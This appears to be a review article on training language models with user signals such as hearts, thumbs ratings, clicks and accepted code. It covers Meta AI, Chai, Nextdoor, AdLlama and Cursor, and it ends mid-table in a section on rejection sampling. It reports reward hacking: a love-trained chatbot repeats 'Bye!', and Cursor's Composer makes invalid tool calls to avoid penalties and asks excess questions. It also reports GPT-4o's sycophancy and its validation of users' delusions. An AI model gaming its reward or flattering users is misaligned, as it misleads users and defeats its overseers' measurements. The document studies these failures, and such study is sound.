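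The method also adapts quickly to individuals. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. The same speed would help someone steer a chatbot towards unsafe behaviour, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell benign signals from adversarial ones. Williams and colleagues had similarly noted that personalisation can look much like a hidden harmful behaviour that appears only with certain users.

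Personal complaints, such as the one about the vegan recipe, need a different solution. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each follow-up into parts and classify each part by its relation to the original request. If every valid answer would have to satisfy a correction, that correction changes the chatbot's default behaviour. An optional preference instead trains a separate component, which decides whether a similar refinement suits a later request. The system does not train on unrelated or unclear parts.

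For example, "The date is wrong, and can you explain it with a cooking analogy?" contains one correction and one preference. Li and colleagues' approach relies on the language model to separate the two. If the model mistakes the preference for a correction, one user's request for a cooking analogy will affect the answers all users get. Li and colleagues report strong results on two benchmarks, one of which uses simulated feedback.

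### Which biases text removes

Follow-up text removes some of the biases that Nie and colleagues found in user signal models. The token-level method compares two probabilities for the same response in the same conversation, so recognising a popular task or a happy user is not enough to lower the loss. The method also ignores the last response in a conversation, because no message follows it. This prevents a goodbye from getting credit for being last, but it also means that an answer gets no credit if it solves the problem and ends the conversation.

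The problem of delayed feedback is only partly solved. A user who answers a clarifying question usually supplies the missing details, and a model given those details in hindsight may rate an immediate answer above the question. In the birthday dinner example, the question about the number of guests looks unnecessary once the user has said there will be eight.

Methods that learn from users' written replies also miss people who leave disappointed without writing back. They don't help when a user sincerely welcomes flattery or a false claim, either. A reply like "Thank you, you're the only one who understands me" gives more information than a thumbs-up, but it can reinforce the same response a thumbs-up would.

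*Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of small models that learn from their users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. This fits the finding that feedback worked well in the game with shapes, while users in the simulated bookings approved of tickets that didn't exist. It also suggests learning from later actions, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, which can reveal what the user couldn't see at the time. These could expose a false confirmation, but perhaps not until the user tries to travel.

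## Live tests of models trained on user signals

Several companies have run live tests of models trained on user signals, and most report gains. These results are the best evidence for optimising such signals directly. Experiments with simulated users can only show what might go wrong, because simulated users approve of whatever their prompts specify.

The argument for training on user signals is that every score used in training has flaws, including a preference model's, and user signals at least come from the people who use the product. New ones also arrive every day. A team can give the signal a small weight, stop training early and watch for strange behaviour. If a randomised test then shows that people respond better to the new model, it matters much less that training on the signal could in theory have made the model worse.

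### Training Meta AI for hearts

Han and colleagues ran the most direct test of this argument on a chatbot. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same repeated best-of-4 method and a KL penalty. Every version's reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, but the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

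| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of real hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

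The two love-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their responses were almost the same length as the baseline's. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions ended their responses with about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?"

P[Love] was trained on reactions to older models, but training a new model against it still changed how live users reacted. The model trained with the larger weight on P[Love] also received more hearts, as we would expect if the training caused the increase. Direct optimisation can therefore sometimes work, despite Nie and colleagues' warning about it.

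The gain came with a drop in helpfulness, which Han and colleagues reported as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because adding 10 to every preference score would shrink them without changing any comparison. The score differences, 0.07 and 0.25, are easier to interpret. If they were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 52% and 56% of the time, respectively. In CharacterFlywheel, the reward model gave each new pre-launch version a win rate of 53.6% to 57.6% over the previous one. The two reward models are different, but the larger love weight seems to have lost about as much as one of those updates gained.

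On prompts designed to provoke safety violations, the violations rose by more than a tenth in both love-trained versions. They didn't rise further with the larger weight.

### Goodbyes and the heart rate

Some of the new behaviour was plainly reward hacking. When a user typed gibberish or just "ok", the version with a love weight of 0.3 sometimes said "Bye!" turn after turn. In another example, a love-trained model responded to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

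Han and colleagues saw the repeated goodbyes only at a weight of 0.3 and classed the model trained at 0.1 as free of visible reward hacking. But that model used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and produced half as many questions, so it seems to have had a milder form of the same problem.

Goodbyes probably explain little of the gain in hearts. In a million responses, the 0.3 version used "bye" about 20,800 more times than the baseline. In the training data, messages with "bye" were about twice as likely as average to receive a heart. At a base rate of 0.1%, that means one extra heart per thousand goodbyes, so the extra goodbyes would account for about 21 of the 280 hearts gained. For the 0.1 version, the same calculation gives 13 out of 97. Farewells without the word "bye" would add to these figures, but much of the gain must have come from something else, such as the warmer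 tone.

Shorter conversations could also raise the rate of hearts without making anyone happier, because the researchers counted hearts per message and people often give one heart at the end of a conversation. Suppose 1 in 100 conversations gets a heart and each has 10 chatbot messages, so the rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot says goodbye sooner and conversations shrink to 9 messages, the rate rises to 0.11%, even though hearts per conversation stay the same. Conversations about 9% shorter would produce the whole gain of the 0.1 version, and conversations 22% shorter would produce that of the 0.3 version. Data on hearts per user would settle the question, but the paper reports only the rate per message.

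The smaller gain is also statistically fragile. The significance test treats every prompt as independent, although the researchers assigned whole users to each version and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. Such clustering multiplies the variance of the heart rate by roughly:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of messages per user and ρ is the correlation between reactions to two messages from the same user. The reported p-value for the 0.1 version is 0.034, but it would rise to just over 0.05 with ten messages per user and a correlation of only 0.02. The 28% gain would become insignificant only if the variance were about nine times as large.

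Han and colleagues conclude that trying several weights effectively limits over-optimisation, and that "friendliness hacks" put a hard limit on how far they can optimise for P[Love]. They tested only two non-zero weights, so they can't say where that limit is. The version with a weight of 0.1 has the better trade-offs, but it is also the one whose benefit is in doubt.

Each of the three rewards had its own set of prompts. For prompts in the love set, training used only P[Love] to choose among the candidate responses, so an abrupt goodbye was not penalised for being unhelpful. The researchers therefore suggest optimising P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect the helpfulness model to give a goodbye a high score when the user is leaving and a low score when it makes no sense, but they left the experiment for future work.

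### Longer chats and returning users on Chai

Two years earlier, the Chai platform had tested user signals on social chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional people. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes a system built on GPT-J (6 billion parameters), which the researchers had fine-tuned on novels. For each message, the system generated four responses, and a much smaller reward model chose which one the user saw. The reward was used only to select responses, not to train the chatbot, though the researchers regarded this as a step towards reinforcement learning.

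In the main comparison, new users were assigned to a chatbot that used either no reward model or one of three, and were followed for 30 days. The first reward model predicted whether the user would keep writing, the second whether the user would accept the response without asking for another, and the third whether the user would do both.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rate of retries | Users still active on day 30 |
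|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All three reward models improved all three measures. But the one that selected for continued conversation lengthened chats the most and improved retention the least, so a team that measured only conversation length would have chosen the model with the smallest gain in retention.

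The paper reports margins of about 4.5 percentage points on each retention figure but does not define them. If they are standard errors, the 12.6-point advantage of "doesn't retry" over "keeps writing" is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but not certain. The advantage of "both" over "doesn't retry" is too small to establish.

Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5 points for a tenfold increase in the model's size. Star ratings were less useful, because 84% of ratings gave the maximum of four stars. A model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while a model trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%.

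Conversation length also depends on things other than the text. Adding one second of delay to each response made conversations 3% shorter, and adding two seconds made them 6% shorter. So if a new chatbot is also faster, some of its gain in engagement may come from speed.

The researchers relied on user behaviour and did not measure quality separately, because they considered human evaluation subjective, expensive and hard to scale. The fall in retries is some evidence that people liked the responses more, but nobody checked whether the chosen responses were more hostile or manipulative. They might have been, since selecting for replies in the BlenderBot experiment produced more controversial and unfriendly messages.

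*Rewarding Chatbots* also seems to be an unfinished draft. Several results are given as "X%", and the abstract reports gains in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in the tables is 51%. Chai Research wrote on its blog that better language models lead directly to better user experiences, engagement and retention. The 30-day test supports the link to retention, but engagement and retention could be high even when the user experience is poor, for example if someone returns every night and wishes they didn't.

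### Clicks on emails and advertisements

Emails and advertisements have an advantage over chat as a source of user signals. A company can show two versions of the same text to thousands of people and compare the clicks on each, while chat logs lack such a comparison.

*Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes such comparisons at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Nextdoor emails its users individual posts, and the subject line had always been the first few words of the post. When the researchers had ChatGPT write the subject lines instead, people clicked less. In one example, ChatGPT's "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" got 56% as many clicks as the post's first few words. ChatGPT's line was more informative but looked like marketing.

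The researchers then sent each post to some users with the original line and to others with ChatGPT's line. They labelled the line with more clicks as the winner and dropped posts with fewer than 300 emails or a difference of less than 10%. A reward model trained on about 50,000 such pairs picked the winner 67% of the time. In the live system, it chose between the two lines for each post.

| Subject lines | Change in sessions compared with the original lines |
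|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes a new line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts a line from the post | −2.8% |
| Reward model chooses between the extracted and original lines | +1% |

Weekly active users also rose by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. ChatGPT had been trained on human judgments of quality, but the lines it wrote did worse than those from a simple rule until a model trained on clicks could reject them. For this narrow purpose, user behaviour provided information that general training had not.

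Choosing among five ChatGPT lines raised the average reward score by 42% over a single line, compared with 18% for choosing between two, but did not clearly improve engagement further in the live test. Over-optimisation could explain this result, though Zeng and colleagues suspect random noise from the way that experiment was set up.

Some of the reward model's correct predictions show the limits of clicks as a measure of preference. The model correctly predicted that "Good morning neighbors" would get fewer clicks than a line from the same post about a boyfriend who had left and taken the only car. Those clicks don't show whether the post's author wanted neighbours to be emailed about her break-up.

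Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their text in several ways. For *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs of human-written ads that were identical except for the main text. The reward model learned to prefer the ad with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views). The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with the reward model's scores as the reward.

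The reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs, partly because the labels were noisy. The researchers required at least 2,000 views per advertisement. With 2,000 views, an advertisement with a true click-through rate of 3% would get 60 clicks on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, so two equally good texts will often have quite different click counts.

Even so, AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, in a ten-week test with 34,849 American advertisers (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7% to 13%). Half the advertisers got AdLlama and half got a version trained only to imitate good examples. Unlike the hearts experiment, this one was randomised and analysed by advertiser, so data from a few large accounts were not counted as thousands of independent observations. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of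 their text. This suggests that they liked its versions, but it may also account for some of the extra clicks, because Facebook's delivery system had more variations to choose from.

AdLlama is strong evidence that reinforcement learning on a behavioural signal can work. The policy generated new text and the reward model scored it, as in any online reinforcement learning. However, Jiang and colleagues call the process a single round of offline learning because the click data came from old advertisements.

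But the team also had several protections. Training reliably raised the reward score, but after a certain point the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgments to decide when to stop. They also penalised length. After release, an advertiser had to select each text before it was shown to the public, so the person paying for the advertisement could reject bad text. Chatbot responses usually reach the user without such a check.

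Clicks were a proxy here too. Advertisers ultimately want purchases, but purchases are so rare that their rate is much noisier than the click rate, so Jiang and colleagues used clicks. They don't report whether purchases rose.

### Training on accepted code

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has made the most direct use of live user feedback in training. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model directly on whether programmers accept its suggestions, without a reward model.

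The basic reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is therefore higher for making a suggestion than for making none only when p is above 25%. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

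To improve the model, Cursor needs to know how the average reward changes with the model's weights. Write π(a) for the probability of action a, such as a particular suggestion, and R(a) for its reward. Since the gradient of π(a) equals π(a) times the gradient of ln π(a):

gradient of Σ π(a)R(a) = Σ π(a) × R(a) × gradient of ln π(a)

The right-hand side is an average over the current model's actions, so Cursor can estimate it from logged suggestions and users' decisions. But the estimate is correct only for the model that made those suggestions. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh decisions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say this cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

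The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if programmers had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, the new model would make 79 in the same situations, and they would accept 25 and reject 54, compared with 75 rejected before. Programmers would be interrupted less often but get about the same amount of useful code. The post doesn't describe how Cursor made the comparison or give a margin of error.

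*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. It can release a new version about every five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The agent's responses were also 10.3% faster. If programmers dislike waiting as much as Chai's users did, speed may explain some of the fall in complaints.

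Composer learned two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not produce a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

Both hacks work the same way as Tab's intended behaviour. When an attempt has a negative expected reward, the model does better by taking an action worth zero. Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent in such cases, but it didn't want Composer to issue broken commands. The company fixed the first hack by counting broken commands as negative examples. It discovered the second through monitoring, which showed that Composer had begun to edit code less often, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits.

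In the hearts experiment, P[Love] halved the number of questions because people seldom put a heart on one, whereas Composer's reward multiplied them because asking was safe. Whether a user signal encourages or discourages clarifying questions depends on how the team turns behaviour into a score.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking riskier but also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done. They treat each hack as a bug report. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model "by definition". But such a reward is hard to design, and staff discovered the excess of questions through monitoring, not through a fall in the reward. Still, frequent updates gave the company a chance to correct the reward before the questioning became extreme. Han and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, learned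 from reactions to earlier models.

### Why accepted code may be a better signal

Every suggestion that Tab shows produces feedback, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't, but the company can learn almost nothing from a missing heart. Tab's feedback also applies to one specific piece of code, while a heart may be a reaction to the whole conversation.

A programmer can usually inspect and run a code suggestion, and has to work with the result, so their approval is more informative than a reaction with no consequences for the user. Flattery can also do little to win approval, because it doesn't affect whether the code works. Someone who asks a chatbot character whether their partner is treating them unfairly can't test the answer in the same way, and may want a particular one.

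Cursor can also track what happens after a programmer accepts a suggestion. The programmer may delete it ten minutes later, so whether Composer's edits persist is a better measure than acceptance alone. The equivalent in chat would be whether the user still thought the advice was good after acting on it, which chat logs seldom show.

Programmers can accept bad code without realizing it. A security flaw, for example, may remain in a program for years, so a reward based on persistence would count it as a success. Small, obvious suggestions are also easier to accept than ambitious ones, which is presumably one reason Tab's reward accounts for size. As agents take on longer tasks, programmers may check less of what they accept. Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about longer tasks. They expect feedback to be rarer but clearer because the user judges a complete outcome.

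Nobody has trained the same model on both kinds of signal and compared the results, so the only evidence for code's advantage is these arguments and Cursor's own reports. The advantage would also be smaller for a chatbot that helps with code but learns from thumbs-ups, because it depends as much on which user action the company records as on the subject.

### What the tests counted as success

Most of these teams measured success with the signal they had optimised or with something close to it.

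| System | Signal behind the training or selection | Main live result | More distant outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts | Hearts per message | None reported |
| Chai | Replies and retries | Conversation length and retries | Retention after 30 days |
| Nextdoor | Clicks on emails | Sessions | Weekly active users and advertising revenue |
| AdLlama | Clicks on advertisements | Clicks per view | Number of variations that advertisers created |
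| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Acceptance rate | None reported |
| Cursor Composer | User responses, including to edits | Dissatisfied follow-ups | Edits that remain in the code |

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a reusable system that trains a coding model on accepted and rejected suggestions, runs an A/B test, and releases the new version if its acceptance rate is higher.

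Measuring the optimised signal in a live test is still worthwhile, because a reward model may give high scores to responses that real users dislike, and counting real hearts or clicks will reveal the error. These counts can't show whether people are rewarding something that is bad for them. The chatbot whose simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful habits would have looked successful in an A/B test, because it had learned to get their approval.

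Published tests are also skewed towards successes, because the companies chose which results to announce and a team whose model lost users has little reason to publish the result.

Live tests often rely on metrics close to the training signal, largely because better outcomes are harder to measure. Purchases are rarer than clicks. A retention test takes several groups of users and a month, and Cursor can release more than a hundred versions of Composer in that time. Human evaluation is slow, but it doesn't need to cover every version. For the hearts experiment, a few hundred blind comparisons between the three versions would have helped show whether people thought the warmer responses were better, and counting hearts per user would have required no new data.

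## Two releases that went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in an A/B test, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Five months earlier, Meta had released version 12 of its social chatbot. Meta's preference model, applied to users' conversations, showed a larger improvement over the previous version than it had for any earlier release, but active users chatted less. Nie and colleagues cite both incidents in their case against optimising user signals directly. The companies' own accounts are good evidence of these events but much weaker evidence of their causes.

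### OpenAI's sycophantic update

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began to release the update |
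| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and, late that night, changed its system prompt (the standing instructions it reads before each conversation) |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published a first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Published a longer explanation |

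OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning with a weighted mix of rewards based on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

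Changes that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful one. Suppose training reinforces whichever of two responses scores higher, and an honest response starts 1 point ahead of a flattering one. If three changes each shift the difference by 0.4 points in favor of the flattering response, any one of them leaves the honest response ahead, but all three together put the flattering response ahead by 0.2 points.

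| Changes in the update | Lead of the honest response |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Any one | 0.6 |
| Any two | 0.2 |
| All three | −0.2 |

If the model became sycophantic only when all three changes were combined, a team testing them one at a time would find that it still favored honesty. The team could then blame any of the three, because leaving out any one would have prevented the problem. To measure how much the thumbs reward contributed, OpenAI would have to train versions of the update that each left out one change, then compare how sycophantic they were. Neither of its explanations reports such a comparison, so the thumbs reward plausibly contributed, but this has not been established.

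*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and simpler explanation, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also describes thumbs feedback as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models, so the April update was probably not the first to use it.

Some of the sycophancy also predated the April update. Chief executive Sam Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the annoying personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. The reward added in April can't explain that earlier sycophancy, although previous training on thumbs ratings might have contributed.

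### Why the update passed its tests

Before a launch, OpenAI runs offline evaluations and then a small A/B test that tracks thumbs ratings, users' choices between two side-by-side responses, and usage patterns. The April update did well in both. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

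Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the metrics and launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The New York Times published a less flattering account of the decision in November 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, users returned more often to a version called "HH" internally, which made it the favourite in A/B tests. The team in charge of the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management prioritised engagement. In OpenAI's account, testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Favourable user data outweighed the experts' doubts in both accounts, but they differ on how clear the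 warning was.

If OpenAI's early assessment is right, user signals failed both as a reward and as a launch test. Using them as a reward helped make the model more agreeable, and the signals in the launch test were favorable to the resulting model. The test's failure is better documented, because OpenAI observed the test results directly but inferred the effect of the reward. Thumbs ratings in the test were also a poor check on a reward built from the same kind of ratings.

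Users liked the model in the test and then complained about it in public, perhaps because flattery is pleasant for a few days and then becomes irritating. That would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. People who disliked the change may also have been a minority whose reactions had little effect on the average.

Averages are even worse at revealing rare, serious harm. If an update drew one user in 10,000 into a dangerous conversation each week, a test with 100,000 users would include about ten such people a week, too few to move any overall measure. After a release to 500 million users, there would be 50,000 a week.

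The Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These figures can't measure the harm from the April update, which was live for only a few days. The Decoder notes that Altman was already receiving emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before, and that the chatbot was validating some users' delusions.

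### What OpenAI has said since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It said it was revising its use of feedback in training to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

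In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback" but didn't explain how. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It would still pay attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

But HH had won on return visits, according to the Times, and people may also go back to a chatbot because it always takes their side.

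OpenAI remained interested in user signals. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported on a memo in which Altman declared a "code red" over competition with Google. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, the newspaper found that Altman wanted "better use of user signals". Tangermann interprets this to mean more engagement, even if sycophancy increases, but the quoted phrase doesn't specify which signals OpenAI would use or how.

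Altman also wanted OpenAI to be at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which users choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Unlike thumbs ratings, these choices supply the pairs that a preference model needs, which avoids the problems of silent users and popular topics.

Users can still choose flattery. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study from March 2026 in which 11 models sided with people over personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering responses and became more convinced that they were right. OpenAI's A/B tests already included side-by-side choices, and the April update still passed them, so replacing thumbs ratings with comparisons would not be enough to prevent a similar failure.

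OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. In late October 2026, Tom’s Guide reported a further update to reduce excessive flattery, mainly for people who use ChatGPT free or on the Go subscription. That month Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed features that made ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people on the platform. Many changes to training could make the models less flattering, so a reduction doesn't show how much weight OpenAI now gives to thumbs ratings or return visits.

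### Meta's version 12

V12 went live on 25 November 2024. Nie and colleagues used a seven-day A/B test and their preference models to compare it with the previous version.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in engagement breadth | +0.05% | −0.40% to +0.48% |
| Change in engagement depth | −2.9% | −5.6% to −0.2% |
| Pointwise preference-model win rate, user traffic | 70.7% | Not reported |
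| Pairwise preference-model win rate, user traffic | 66.8% | Not reported |
| Pointwise preference-model win rate, internal traffic | 43.7% | Not reported |

"User traffic" means conversations from the public product. "Internal traffic" comes from contractors, researchers and content specialists who test the chatbot through a company interface.

The interval for depth barely excludes zero, so V12 may have done little harm. It was also compared with V11, which had raised depth by 18.2%, so V12's users were probably still chatting more than V10's had. It is more certain that V12 brought no measurable benefit despite its high win rate. The test rules out a gain in breadth of more than about half a percent.

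Nie and colleagues attribute V12's problems to over-optimisation of the reward model. They say reinforcement learning pushed V12 towards responses for which the preference model had low confidence. They treat the gap between the two pointwise win rates as evidence that V12 had overfitted to the kind of user conversations used to train the preference model.

The preference model's low accuracy on new data makes this plausible. In the batch of 18 November, a week before V12's release, a model trained on annotations up to 18 October agreed with the annotators on 55.7% of pairs from pre-written conversations but only 51.0% of pairs from live chats, barely better than guessing. Nie and colleagues don't identify the model that guided V12, and disagreement among annotators would lower any model's accuracy. Still, a score this unreliable on new conversations has plenty of errors that training can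 exploit.

Overfitting to user traffic can't be the whole explanation, though, because the A/B test was run on those same users. A chatbot that had adapted too closely to their conversations might disappoint Meta's testers, but it should have pleased users. The preference model must have either scored V12's responses to users too highly or measured a quality that didn't make users chat more.

A third possibility is that the preference model was right about most responses, but the win rate was misleading because it doesn't measure the margin of each win. If V12 was 1 point better on 70.7% of prompts and 2.4 points worse on the rest, its average quality would hardly have changed.

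The pairwise model had not guided the training, so it might have exposed the problem. But it also picked V12's response on two-thirds of prompts, perhaps because it had learned from the same annotations as the model that did guide the training and shared some of its errors. Simpler checks showed no problem either. V12 refused fewer acceptable requests than V11 and its responses were almost the same length, which left the internal win rate as the only unusual result.

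The meaning of that internal figure is slightly unclear because Nie and colleagues describe the two pointwise win rates in one place as results on two kinds of conversation, and in another as results from models trained on those two kinds. If one model scored both sets, its scores indicated that V12 had become worse at talking to Meta's testers. If there were two models, their results conflicted, and the result from the one trained on internal conversations was closer to that of the A/B test than the result from the one trained on users' conversations.

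Nie and colleagues mention one visible symptom, a spike in emoji use in V11 and V12, which they corrected by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data. Too many emojis can make a character seem artificial. But V11 was among the most successful versions, so emojis alone can't explain why V12 failed.

### What was in version 12's reward

Nie and colleagues cite V12 when they explain why they keep user signal models out of reinforcement learning, but their paper does not describe it as a failed attempt to train on thumbs-ups. The score that reached 70.7% came from the preference model, and they never state that p(continue) or p(thumb up) was part of the reward in that run. The paper's descriptions of the reward conflict, so either may have been included.

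If the reward came from the preference model alone, V12 is evidence against user signals only by analogy. Meta built that model from curated annotations, and its score still failed when training pushed it too far, so a noisier score from users would probably fail sooner. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it also applies to the preference model, which the team kept using as a reward, with limits on how high its win rate should go.

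If the reward did include user signal models, V12 would be more relevant but still hard to interpret. Nie and colleagues describe the auxiliary scores as a way to reduce overfitting, so these scores might have caused the failure, made it less severe or had no effect. We can't tell which without knowing the scores' weights or having a second run that left the scores out.

The hearts experiment by Han and colleagues is better evidence about cause than either failed release, because the rewards in its three versions differed only in the weight on P[Love]. The releases are more useful for comparing what live tests can catch.

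The preference model's prediction about V12 did not match users' real behaviour. Users chatted less, or at least no more, and the A/B test showed the error within a week. New annotations of V12's responses could then help correct the preference model. GPT-4o's test users, by contrast, did respond well to the sycophantic version, so a more accurate p(thumb up) would have made the update look even safer to release.

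Meta's test would probably have missed that kind of failure too, because a V12 that flattered users into sending more messages would have passed it.

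## User signals as secondary scores in rejection sampling

After V12 failed, Nie and colleagues kept p(continue) and p(thumb up) in a smaller role, helping to choose the responses that the next chatbot learns to imitate. A score has much less influence here than it would as a reward in reinforcement learning. How much less depends on how often the selection is repeated and how the scores are combined, and the paper gives little detail on the latter.

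### How CharacterFlywheel selects its examples

The team rebuilds its set of selected examples for every new version of the chatbot. For each prompt, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a conversation from recent user traffic that needs a response.
2. From a pool of candidate models, find the one that suits this prompt best.
3. Generate k responses with that model.
4. Score the responses and find the highest-scoring one.
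5. If its score reaches a threshold τ, add the prompt and the response to the training set. If not, discard both.

The team filters the prompts for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates, limits any one character to 3% of the conversations, and makes sure that at least 10% are first turns, so the prompts are not a random sample of traffic.

The pool includes models with 405 billion parameters, which Meta develops by the same process but doesn't deploy because the 70-billion-parameter models are cheaper to run. The deployed chatbot therefore learns partly from a larger model. Meta did something similar for *Llama 2* (2023), where only the largest model generated candidates and the smaller ones trained on its selected responses. Any improvement in a new version after this stage may come from the larger model's responses rather than from the scores used to select them.

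Each version starts again from Llama 3.1 70B. Supervised fine-tuning mixes the selected responses with safety examples, examples of image generation and search, fixes for known failures, and Llama 3.1's own fine-tuning data. A short round of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model, then fixes urgent safety and style problems. Online reinforcement learning comes last. These two later stages can strengthen or undo any effect the user signals had on the model through the selected responses.

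The threshold τ in step 5 is hard to set because preference scores aren't comparable across prompts. Longer conversations also tend to score lower, so a single τ would discard more of them. Nie and colleagues don't say what value of τ they used or whether it varies.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, explain that ordinary preference data can't provide such a threshold because an annotator who picks the better of two responses may dislike both. Best-of-n can therefore keep the least bad of several poor candidates. Rho and Lee let annotators reject every response, so a score above zero means that people would accept the response more often than they would reject it. In their experiments, 70% fewer unacceptable responses got through when they applied a threshold to this score.

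### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose a user tells a character that they have a job interview tomorrow and asks how to stay calm. The model writes four responses, with these invented scores:

| Response | Preference score | p(thumb up) |
|---|---|---|
| A: a breathing exercise and an offer to rehearse | 1.9 | 0.020 |
| B: the same exercise, explained more warmly | 1.8 | 0.035 |
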